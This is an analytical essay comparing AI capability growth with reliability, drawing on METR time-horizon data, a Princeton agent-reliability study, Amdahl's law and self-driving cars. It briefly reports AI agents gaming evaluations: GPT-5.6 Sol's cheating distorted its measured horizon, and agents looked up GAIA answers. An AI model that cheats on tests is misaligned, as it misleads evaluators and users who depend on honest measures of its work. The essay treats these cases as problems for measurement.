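AI could plausibly reduce the effort of formal verification a lot. A model can try thousands of proofs, and the proof checker rejects the invalid ones without taking up anyone's time. This is a big advantage over bug reports, which a maintainer has to read to find out whether they are right. People would still have to read the specification, because the checker can't verify that it describes what users want.

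A proof also covers only the properties in its specification. The easiest property to specify is memory safety, which means the program never reads or writes memory it shouldn't. Stenberg estimates that a memory-safe programming language would have prevented 14 of curl's 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, and a proof of memory safety should prevent about the same number. That would leave 67, an improvement of less than a tenth of a nine. The benefit would be larger if severe vulnerabilities got more weight, since the high-severity vulnerability from September was a memory fault.

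Preventing the other 67 would require a specification of how curl should behave in each situation, and a mistake in that specification can be worse than having no proof. If someone had based a specification on the scanner's backwards report, a valid proof would have certified the vulnerable version as correct.

Engineers often can't write the specification they would need to prove that a neural network behaves correctly. Researchers can prove narrow properties, for instance that very small changes to the pixels of a particular image won't change how a network classifies it. But nobody can define a construction zone in terms of pixels, so nobody can prove that a network will always recognise one. A company like Waymo could in principle prove that its conventional code never steers the car into a lane that the network has marked as closed, but the car would still drive into a closed lane if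 the network didn't recognise the cones.

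## AI agents: succeeding sometimes and succeeding every time

Nobody can write a complete specification for an AI agent's job either. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, such as running programs or browsing the web. Engineers can only learn how reliable it is by giving it tasks and counting the failures. Two research groups have done this for many leading models, and their conclusions seem to conflict. METR finds that the length of the tasks agents can complete is growing about equally fast whether they have to succeed half the time or four times in five. A group at Princeton University finds that agents have become much more accurate in two years but only slightly more reliable.

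### What a time horizon measures

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which an agent succeeds with a stated probability. The agent itself is usually several times faster than the expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses 228 tasks, ranging from about a second of human work to more than 20 hours. Most are self-contained jobs in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score.

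METR runs each agent several times on every task and fits a curve to the results. The chance of success on a task of length t is

success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At a 50% success rate, the bracket equals 1, so the horizon is h. At 80%, the bracket equals 1/4, so an agent with a β of 1 has an 80% horizon a quarter as long as its 50% horizon. With a β of 0.5, the 80% horizon is a sixteenth as long as the 50% horizon.

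A model with a 50% success rate can succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knew which tasks were in the first group could give them to the model with some confidence, but the horizon doesn't identify them.

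### Is the gap between 50% and 80% widening?

METR describes the 50% and 80% trends as "very similar" and expects horizons at higher success rates to follow. This description fit its original data. The philosopher Toby Ord notes in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) that the 50% horizon had been doubling every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of about four.

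Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists more recent values from METR's data file, as it stood in October 2026. The last column divides the 50% horizon by the 80% horizon:

| Model | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) | 10.3 |
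| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) | 5.6 |

From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew 2.4-fold and the 80% horizon only 1.4-fold. A commenter on *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post, found this odd because the two had historically grown at the same rate. If the gap really is widening, capability is improving faster than reliability.

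But the widening could easily be noise. The intervals for the two models overlap heavily at both success rates, and the ratio for Mythos Preview, which came out two months after Opus 4.6, is back to 5.6.

The ratio is also sensitive to a few easy tasks. Alexander Barry, in a research note for METR, points out that agents occasionally fail tasks that take a person a few minutes or less. METR's curve can fit such failures only by becoming flatter, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. When Barry edited Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. So a strictly better agent would have had a worse headline figure and a ratio below five.

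Barry also fit the data with the same β for every model, which gives every model the same ratio. This predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's method, which estimates β separately for each model. So the differences between the ratios in the table are probably mostly noise, and Opus 4.6 is only weak evidence that reliability is falling behind.

The same weakness applies to METR's claim that the trends are parallel. In a post for METR, one of the original time-horizon paper's main authors explained that the two horizons aren't fully independent measurements, because both come from a curve with only two parameters. Better results on long tasks can lower an agent's 80% horizon even if its results on short tasks don't change. Even without Opus 4.6, all the ratios are above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio of four, so the gap between the horizons may be widening slowly.

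The 80% horizon also has more than one definition. It can mean the task length at which agents succeed on 80% of attempts across all tasks, including a few nearly impossible ones, or the length at which they have an 80% chance of succeeding on a typical task. Jonas Moss fitted a model that separates the two in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, and the resulting horizons differ by about a factor of ten.

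### Ten minutes or nineteen seconds

An 80% success rate is too low for most unattended work, so a 99% horizon would be more useful. The simplest way to estimate one is Ord's model from 2025, in which the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work. A task twice as long then has the square of the success rate, much as a radioactive sample halves and halves again:

success = 0.5^(t/h)

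In this model, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten. Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, so its 99% horizon would be about 10 minutes.

METR's curve gives a very different answer. To pass through 12 hours (720 minutes) at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%, it needs

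(1/4)^(1/β) = 70/720

which makes 1/β about 1.68. The 99% horizon is then 720 × (1/99)^1.68, or 0.32 minutes. That is 19 seconds.

The two statistical models give the same 50% horizon, but their 99% horizons differ more than 30-fold. The constant failure rate fits Opus 4.6 badly, because it implies an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours, well above the top of METR's interval. But the other model's 99% horizon of 19 seconds is also hard to believe, because it would be the shortest of the six AI models in the table, while Opus 4.6 has the second-longest 50% horizon. The same calculation gives 46 seconds for Opus 4.5 and about three minutes for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mythos Preview.

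METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because small errors in the 80% horizon become very large errors at 99%. If the 50% horizon is exactly 12 hours but the 80% horizon could be anywhere in its interval of 27 to 170 minutes, the 99% horizon could be anywhere from under a second to six minutes.

A METR author estimates that measuring 99% reliability directly would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, which matches the rule of three. METR's whole suite has 228 tasks across all lengths. Many of the new tasks would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to measure how long people take on them.

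The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If 2% of them have a wrong answer key or impossible instructions, no agent can score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon comes out as zero. Existing benchmarks fall far short of this standard. A later review of τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks.

METR can launch about 1,000 agent runs in what should be a day, although repairs and human checks usually stretch an evaluation to one or two weeks. For agents, the last step of the repair cycle therefore depends less on waiting for exposure than on writing good tests. AI could help by drafting tasks and finding mistakes in answer keys, so it might speed up this step more for agents than for cars. A developer might also try to forecast rare failures from a small sample, as Jones and colleagues did for harmful answers, but a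 pass alone doesn't show how close the agent came to failing.

### How long a nine takes if the trends stay parallel

If METR is right that horizons at every success rate grow at the same rate, each additional nine of reliability, meaning a tenfold cut in the failure rate, takes a fixed amount of time. On METR's curve, the failure rate for tasks of length t, much shorter than the horizon h, is about (t/h)^β. Each nine therefore requires h to grow by a factor of 10^(1/β), which is tenfold if β is 1 and about 48-fold at the value of β for Opus 4.6. METR currently estimates that horizons have doubled every 129 days since 2023. At that pace, each nine on tasks of a given length would take between 14 months and two years.

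Ord originally estimated, based on a seven-month doubling time, that each additional nine of reliability takes two years. In his model, agents reach a 99% success rate on tasks of a given length about four years after they reach 50%, and 99.9% two years after that.

This is much better than the outlook for a car fleet of fixed size, where each nine takes ten times as long as the last. It also means faster growth in capability brings faster growth in reliability. According to METR, the 50% horizon doubled about every 196 days over the whole period from 2019 to 2025. Shortening the doubling time from 196 days to 129 would make every nine arrive about 1.5 times as fast, the same speedup as for capability.

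That factor doesn't show how much AI-assisted engineering contributed. AI companies were using AI for more of their work over this period, but they were also spending much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that progress will slow once that spending takes up a sizable share of the total. The fixed time per nine also depends on extrapolating the curve to success rates that METR can't measure.

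For newer models, METR can't reliably measure even the 50% horizon. Only five of its tasks take people 16 hours or more, so it treats estimates above that length as unreliable. Cheating also made GPT-5.6 Sol hard to measure in June 2026. Metavert reports that the model's 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Someone who needs the work done would count cheating as failure, and by that standard GPT-5.6 Sol was no better than Opus 4.6.

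### Does the risk rise or fall during a task?

The shape of the curve might also indicate when agents fail. Ord's constant rate suggests that a long task is a chain of smaller ones, any of which can sink the whole attempt. In February 2026, however, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, changed his mind after seeing an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had fitted a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last:

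success = e^(−(t/λ)^k)

Here λ sets the scale, and k determines how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant if k is 1, rises if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1. Hamilton found values of k below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6. This would mean an agent that has got through the first hour of a task is less likely to fail in the next minute than one that has just started.

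Ord also points out that Hamilton's Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the data about equally well, but Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon a twentieth as long. Much of that difference is probably because the fitted curves already disagree at 80%. A Weibull curve that matches METR's 50% and 80% horizons for Opus 4.6 (12 hours and 70 minutes) gives a 99% horizon of about 7 seconds, compared with 19 seconds from METR's curve.

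Then in November, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) showed that the curve can't settle the question, because it mixes tasks of different difficulty. For example, suppose half of the tasks at every length are hard, with a 50% chance of failure per hour of human work, and half are easy, with a 5% chance. An agent will succeed on 72.5% of one-hour tasks and 57.6% of two-hour tasks. If all tasks were equally hard, a 72.5% success rate at one hour would mean only 52.6% at two hours. The failure rate seems to fall as tasks get longer, even though it is constant within every task.

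Repeated runs can show whether an agent's failure rate is constant or rises during a task. If the rate is constant, the agent is as likely to succeed on two runs of a one-hour task as on one run of a two-hour task. In the example, it succeeds on both one-hour runs 57.6% of the time, which is also its success rate on two-hour tasks. If the rate rises, the agent is more likely to succeed on both one-hour runs than on a single two-hour run, because the second hour of a task is riskier than the first.

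Zhao applied this test to METR's data. For Opus 4.6, succeeding twice on a one-hour task was about as hard as succeeding once on a task of 1.4 hours, with an interval from 1.2 to 1.9. That suggests a rising failure rate, the opposite of what Ord and Hamilton inferred. Nine of the ten leading models in METR's current suite showed the same pattern. But when Zhao used only the tasks METR had timed people on, the result was inconclusive for all ten.

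The test also assumes that runs are independent and that tasks of every length have the same mix of difficulty. Even if both assumptions hold, another explanation is that a task that takes a person twice as long may be more than twice as hard for an agent. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to run agents on shorter and longer versions of the same task.

Studies of how the risk of failure changes during a task don't agree much either. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that the risk accelerates as an agent works. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which covers ten models and 23,392 attempts, also concludes that success falls faster than a constant failure rate predicts. For example, Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. On tasks about four times as long, a constant rate implies 0.758⁴, or 33%, but the model succeeded on only 22%. Average success across all ten models,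 though, fell more slowly than a constant rate predicts, from 76% to 51% rather than to about 34%. It was also slightly higher on the very longest tasks than on the long ones. Qwen3 30B therefore looks like an exception.

It seems clear that agents tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. Zhao cites a finding by Drew Nguyen and William Fithian that in 83% of cases, all of an agent's runs on a METR task had the same result, compared with the roughly 60% that would be expected if runs were independent. Failures that happen every time are easier to fix because engineers can reproduce them, but running the agent again often won't get the task done.

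### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, take a different approach. They start from the standards that engineers use in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries, and divide reliability into four dimensions with twelve metrics:

| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Outcome, kinds of action, order of actions, resources used |
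| Robustness | Does it cope with changed conditions? | Tool failures, changed data formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its confidence match its results? | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how bad is the harm? | Compliance, severity |

An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on 80% of the tasks where it claims 80% confidence. Discrimination measures whether it is more confident on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination.

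Most of these metrics are meant to be independent of accuracy. To measure outcome consistency, for example, Rabanser and colleagues run each task five times, take the share of successes p, and score the task (2p − 1)². A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, and 0.36 if four succeed and one fails. They average consistency, robustness and predictability to get the overall reliability score, but report safety separately because an average could hide rare disasters.

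They tested 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and working with files. They used only the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors. They repeated every task, and also reworded the instructions, made tools fail 20% of the time, changed data formats, and asked the agents how confident they were.

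Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Agents usually recovered from a crashed tool, but many did worse when a user phrased the same request differently. They tended to take the same kinds of action on each run, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways.

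Newer models have also improved more in accuracy than in reliability. The Princeton project's dashboard, *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 to the results from January. All four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models. Reliability again improved slightly on τ-bench, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Neither Princeton nor METR has published such figures for Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model in the TasteVal research tests.

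The update also fixed two problems. Agents had been able to look up some GAIA answers in a file or online. The original formula for outcome consistency also gave a score of zero to any task with mixed results, so it measured the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. The overall conclusion did not change after both corrections.

### How small are the gains?

The dashboard's scores make reliability appear to lag further behind accuracy than it does. The least accurate of the 15 agents succeeded on 16.7% of tasks and had a reliability score of 0.69. The agent with the highest reliability score, 0.87, succeeded on 74.6%. Accuracy more than quadrupled while reliability rose by about a quarter, but reliability couldn't have quadrupled from 0.69 because the maximum score is 1. Reliability still lags, but by much less, when both are measured by their distance from a perfect score. The failure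 rate fell 3.3-fold, from 83.3% to 25.4%, and the shortfall in reliability fell 2.4-fold, from 0.31 to 0.13.

The components of the score partly restore the case for a lag. More than three quarters of the difference between those two agents comes from predictability, which rose from 0.43 to 0.84. The overall score measures predictability only by the Brier score, which depends partly on accuracy. An agent that always claims to be certain gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy, so an overconfident agent can seem to become more predictable merely by getting more answers right. Consistency rose only from 0.72 to 0.82. Robustness rose from 0.92 to 0.94, but it had little room to improve.

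*New Paper*, a blog post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about an earlier version of their paper, notes that the trend would reach perfect reliability in three years if it continued in a straight line. They don't expect this, because they think each tenfold cut in the remaining unreliability will be about as hard as the last, which resembles Karpathy's march of nines. This is a forecast, and the agents they studied haven't yet made one such cut.

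### How both findings can be true

METR measures progress by whether agents succeed on longer tasks, whereas Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton mostly look at how agents behave at whatever accuracy they have reached. In their blog post, they write that accuracy concerns how often agents fail and reliability concerns the nature of those failures.

A made-up example shows how the two can come apart. An old agent always solves 50 of 100 tasks and always fails the other 50. A new agent always solves 70 and solves the other 30 half the time:

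| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 50% | 85% |
| Tasks it always solves | 50 | 70 |
| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The new agent fails less than a third as often, and if it always solves the 50 tasks that the old agent always solved, it is at least as good on every task. Yet it is less consistent, because it sometimes succeeds on tasks where the old agent always failed. If reliability means failing rarely, the new agent is clearly more reliable. But a user may still find it harder to work with, because it can fail tomorrow on something it did correctly today, whereas the old agent's failures were easy to learn and avoid.

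Agents' measured consistency also depends on the choice of tasks. METR's suite runs from one-second tasks to tasks that take days, so many are far too easy or far too hard for a given agent, and its runs on those tasks all succeed or all fail. A benchmark with more tasks near the limit of an agent's ability will produce more mixed results. This probably explains part of the difference between the 83% agreement in METR's data and the 30% to 75% in the earlier version of the Princeton study.

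The disagreement should fade as accuracy rises. If an agent's average failure rate is f, its outcome consistency must be at least (1 − 2f)². That minimum is 0.64 at 90% accuracy, 0.96 at 99% and 0.996 at 99.9%. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but reply that agents are far from that point on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as agents improve. Their reply is stronger for new kinds of work than for old ones, because a company's existing task, such as processing refunds, doesn't get harder each year.

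Both studies mostly describe progress towards the first nine, because they include too few runs to reveal much about later ones. If an agent succeeds on all five runs of a task, its true failure rate on that task could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Pooling tasks helps, but 26 tasks with five runs each give 130 runs. Even with no failures, that would show only that the failure rate is below about 2.3%. METR's parallel trends are a reason to hope that later nines will follow at a steady pace, though Princeton's results suggest that this may not happen automatically.

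### Are people any more reliable?

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan think that agents working alone where mistakes are costly need three to five nines of accuracy before consistency and predictability stop mattering, and doubt that agents are on track to reach that level. One objection is that most people don't reach it either. Barry mentions research that puts human error on trivial tasks at between one in 200 and one in 100, or barely more than two nines of accuracy. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* gives a human success rate of about 73% on OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks that take people about two minutes. If a clerk gets one invoice in 50 wrong, an agent that gets one in 100 wrong is an improvement, even though it misses the three-nines threshold. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers for the same reason.

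METR's data allow a rough comparison between people and agents. In the original study, people succeeded on about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. Ord noticed that they succeeded on more than 20% of 12-hour tasks, whereas a constant failure rate would have given 0.4%. (His essay gives 6.25%, but that is the figure for six hours.) Hamilton's k for people is 0.37, lower than for the agents. If people had the same 50% horizon as an agent, they would therefore do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

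A curve with that k and a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours gives people an 80% horizon of about four minutes, compared with over an hour for Opus 4.6. This would mean that agents overtook people at both success rates some time ago, but the curve is unreliable. It also gives people a 99% horizon of less than a tenth of a second, which is absurd, and the data behind it are poor. METR hired skilled outsiders who had never seen the projects, and they often failed for reasons that had little to do with the difficulty of the task. The curve also combines people of different ability, which can make a failure rate seem to fall just as a mixture of tasks can. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a LessWrong discussion of agents and human horizons, warns against over-interpreting its own headline figure and calls for better human baselines.

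Nobody seems to have run the Princeton tests on people. A person would remember their first attempt at a task, so researchers would need five people for each task instead of one person repeating it five times. They could reword the instructions, break the tools and ask for confidence ratings as before. It would be especially useful to know whether people are better than agents at recognising when they are likely to be wrong, because an employee who knows when to ask for help may be safer than an agent that makes fewer mistakes. On τ-bench, most models' confidence was no better than chance at picking out their failures.

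The right human comparison also depends on what the agent replaces. Aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which no single pilot could achieve. It relies on crews, checklists and backup systems that catch individual mistakes. An agent that takes over one person's job in such a system can reasonably be held to that person's standard, provided the checks still catch its mistakes.

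Checks may not work if another copy of the agent does them. Suppose a clerk gets 2% of invoices wrong and a colleague catches nine in ten of those mistakes, so 0.2% of invoices are paid wrong. An agent gets only 1% wrong, but a second copy of the same model shares many of its blind spots and catches only half the mistakes. The company then pays 0.5% of invoices wrong, two and a half times as many as with the clerk, even though the agent makes half as many mistakes.

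## Whether reliability must lag: the argument and the replies

Reliability may lag behind capability only until AI tools improve, or it may lag for a structural reason that better tools won't remove. The argument for a structural lag runs as follows:

1. Each added nine of reliability takes much more exposure than the one before.
2. AI speeds up thinking and coding, but not road miles, patients' recovery or regulators' reviews.
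3. Researchers can often test a new capability on a benchmark within hours, while engineers working on safety-critical reliability have to wait for rare failures.
4. AI therefore speeds up a smaller share of the work on reliability, so the speed-up factor for reliability is smaller.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, which comes from the study of parallel computers, puts numbers on this argument. Suppose AI speeds up a share f of a project's time by a factor of s. That share shrinks to f/s, while the rest, 1 − f, takes as long as before. The overall speed-up is therefore

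S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

| Speed-up of the assisted work (s) | f = 20% | f = 50% | f = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 6.9 |
| Unlimited | 1.25 | 2 | 10 |

Suppose, for illustration, that f is 90% for capability and 50% for reliability. Tools that double the speed of the assisted work then give overall speed-ups of 1.8 and 1.3, a difference that would be hard to notice in real data. Tools that make that work 20 times faster give speed-ups of 6.9 and 1.9. A small lag today is therefore weak evidence that the lag will stay small.

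Tools that fast may arrive soon. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a set of forecasts from the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes software engineers at the leading AI companies twice as fast, and that the gain over unassisted work doubles every five months. At that pace, AI would make them 20 times as fast in just under two years. Other estimates of the current speedup are lower.

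For a fleet of fixed size, f also shrinks with each nine. In the earlier illustration, a nine took four months of engineering and six of waiting, so f was 40%. If the next nine takes the same engineering but ten times the exposure, the wait grows to 60 months and f falls to 6%. Even instant engineering would then speed up that nine by only 7%.

Amdahl's law assumes that engineering and waiting happen one after the other, but engineers usually make repairs while the fleet is driving. If eight months of repairs overlap completely with six months of driving, the nine takes eight months. Making the repairs ten times faster cuts this to six months, and speeding them up further saves no more time because the driving still takes six months.

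### What the real shares might be

Nobody seems to have measured f across a whole company for either kind of work. For capability research, the best evidence is what researchers say. In 2024, two participants in Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* expected that within five years agents would carry out experiments from written descriptions. Their accounts of how they spent their time suggested that this could automate half or more of their work.

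Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five researchers from leading AI companies to imagine each employee replaced by 30 digital copies that think 30 times as fast. They guessed that this 900-fold increase in thinking would make AI progress 2 to 20 times faster. Under Amdahl's law, those answers imply that f, the share of the work that speeds up, is between 50% and 95%. Most of the researchers said the main limit was the time experiments take to run.

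METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) also uses Amdahl's law. It assumes that AI had automated 25% to 50% of AI research and development by January 2026, which would give a speed-up of 1.33 to 2. Its author, Thomas Kwa, calls the inputs educated guesses.

Waymo's closed-lane recall provides one real figure for reliability. The first fix took 29 of the 136 days between the May incidents and the next known ones, so f was about 21%. Tenfold faster engineering would therefore have sped up the whole cycle by a factor of 1.2. The same tools would speed up capability research by a factor of 1.8 to 6.9 if the researchers' guesses are right. This fits the argument, but it compares a handful of guesses with a single repair.

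### Safety limits on the spread of AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the Princeton study of agents, make a broader version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned games such as chess by playing against itself. Both improved through a feedback loop in which a better system produced better data, which then improved the system. This process took a few hours for AlphaZero but more than two decades for cars, because safety limited how much the driving could expand with each round.

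Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will keep spreading slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences, however fast the underlying methods improve. According to O'Reilly, Narayanan expects this to hold even if AI begins to improve itself. The critique *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that there is a gap between capability and reliability and that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical fields, but objects to using these points to play down AI's impact.

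The slow spread of AI is only indirect evidence about reliability, though. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting crime or child mistreatment, and found that most relied on decades-old statistics. This shows that institutions are cautious, perhaps because newer methods fail too often, because nobody has shown how often they fail, or because changing the system is a lot of trouble.

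Their example from medicine is also different from a long-tail failure. A tool from the health-records company Epic seemed accurate at predicting sepsis in internal tests, but it missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its predictions partly relied on diagnoses doctors had already made. A modest number of patients is enough to reveal a failure this common. An AI reviewer could also have questioned that input before any hospital used the tool.

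### Getting exposure faster

A company can collect exposure in parallel, so exposure need not take a fixed amount of time, as the second premise assumes. Waymo's driverless mileage doubled about every six months from late 2023 to mid-2026, or grew tenfold about every 20 months. In the simple model of the tail, a fleet growing at that rate gains a nine every 20 months, even if each nine takes ten times the exposure of the one before.

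Fleet growth also depends partly on engineering. A company can put more cars on the road once it has fixed the failures that worry its customers and regulators, so fixing them faster can bring exposure sooner. Failures can also reduce exposure, as when Waymo lost driverless freeway miles because of its closed-lane failures. AI can therefore speed up exposure indirectly, but how much depends on whether unfixed failures or the cost of more cars is limiting the fleet.

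Parallel exposure helps less when harm takes time to appear. Following 1,000 patients for a year and 10,000 patients for five weeks both provide about 1,000 patient-years of data, but the second trial would miss a side effect that begins after six months. Similarly, testing more cars in July won't show how the software will handle a city's first snow. Neither money nor AI-assisted engineering can shorten the minimum wait for such failures, though a good simulation might replace some of it.

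Regulatory review is a different kind of delay because much of it is reading and analysis. A company could use AI to write its safety case, and a regulator could use AI to check it. Regulators have delayed some of Waymo's returns to service, such as its return to California's freeways, more than they have delayed its repairs. Review time matters more in medicine, where a regulator usually has to approve a new drug before companies can sell it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which restates their position, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on AI's power should come from outside the AI system. Some delay is therefore a policy choice that governments might keep even if AI made faster reviews possible.

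### Removing many failures at once

The first premise assumes that engineers remove rare failures one type at a time. A more general model might remove a whole class, as Patel suggested to Karpathy. A driving model that has learned what roadworks are for could handle many cone arrangements it was not trained on. If a new model prevented 90% of the failures at every level of rarity, the system would gain a nine of reliability without more exposure.

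This is the best reply to the claim that reliability has to lag, because it implies that capability research also improves reliability. Many failures seem to come from poor understanding. Narayanan and Kapoor mention "Sydney", Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which behaved bizarrely in long conversations that its developers apparently hadn't anticipated. A better model might have behaved normally, and an AI tester could have held thousands of long conversations before release. METR's results for agents also support this reply, since the capability gains that let agents attempt longer tasks also make them fail less often on shorter ones.

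But a new model can introduce new failures, as Waymo's new prediction method did at school buses. Showing that a general improvement worked also takes a lot of use. If a new model cuts the failure rate from one in 10,000 trips to one in 100,000, the company needs about 300,000 trips without a failure to show it, and the old model's record provides little evidence about the new one. In a field that allows AI only after its reliability has been shown this way, the improvement could exist for years before anyone could rely on it.

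The third premise has a similar weakness, because the quick feedback that capability research gets from benchmarks can be wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the easiest tasks to score are the least like professional work. Their example is GPT-4, which reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, though this did not show that it could practise law. Some of the apparent lag may therefore arise because benchmarks overstated capability. Some reliability work, such as searching code for memory errors, also gets very quick feedback. The premise is strongest for failures in the physical world that no quick test can reproduce.

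### Building reliable systems from unreliable parts

Engineers can also make a system more reliable without improving its main component. Suppose a program fails once in 1,000 runs, and a backup that takes over when it fails has the same failure rate. If their failures are independent, both fail only once in a million runs, so the backup adds three nines of reliability.

A backup helps much more if its failures are independent of the first program's. If 5% of the first program's failures also make the backup fail, both fail about once in 20,000 runs, and the backup adds only 1.3 nines. AI makes a second program cheaper to write, but two programs from the same model may share mistakes, as in the earlier example of an agent checking another copy's invoices. A backup that uses different sensors, or simple rules instead of a neural network, is more likely to fail at different times.

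Redundancy can also reduce the number of test runs needed to demonstrate reliability. Directly showing that the combined system fails less than once in a million runs takes about 3 million runs without a failure. The company could instead show that the main program fails less than once in 1,000 runs, then test the backup on 3,000 recorded cases where the main program failed. If the backup handled all of them, it would probably miss fewer than one in 1,000 such cases. This takes far less time once the recordings exist, and an AI search could supply many of them. But the recorded failures have to resemble future ones, and the test will miss the rarest failures if those are the ones neither program can handle.

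A fallback is an action meant to be safe that a system takes when it can't do its job, such as stopping the car or asking a person for help. If a car meets a situation it can't handle once every 10,000 miles but detects the problem and stops safely 99% of the time, it makes a dangerous mistake only once every million miles. Waymo's cars can also ask remote staff for advice. Fallbacks work only if the car detects the problem, and nothing triggers a stop when it mistakes a closed lane for an open one. A fallback can also be dangerous, as it was when the Cruise car in San Francisco pulled over.

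The quickest way to make a system more reliable is to restrict where it operates. Waymo ended its freeway failures by taking its cars off freeways, which required no new driving software. But this gives up a capability, and the company faces the original problem again when it wants to return to freeways.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend many of these methods, including fail-safes, redundancy, and simple, reliable AI systems that monitor more capable but less reliable ones. These methods could therefore narrow the gap that they expect to slow AI down. How far this works depends on the job. An agent that drafts refunds can easily leave unusual ones to a person, while a car at 65 miles per hour has to act within seconds.

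### Self-driving cars as a guide to AI timelines

Some forecasters treat the slow progress of self-driving cars as a warning about AI in general. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that a human-level AI should at least be able to drive, so it should arrive no sooner than self-driving cars. He cites Chris Urmson's view that self-driving would take 30 to 50 years.

If human-level AI has to do everything a person can, this follows from the definition. We can infer much less from it about when AI will do some particular job other than driving. Abilities have also arrived in a different order than many people would guess. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had chosen AI experiments more efficiently than the best human experts in TasteVal, while Waymo's cars were still driving into closed lanes.

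The AI researcher Paul Christiano drew a more limited lesson from losing a bet on self-driving cars. Early in 2016 he bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023, and in April he put the chance at 60%. In *Self-driving car bets* (2023), he wrote that 30% to 40% would have been a better estimate. He concluded that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much bigger than benchmarks suggest, and that this applies throughout machine learning. He also gave sceptical forecasts only slightly more weight than before.

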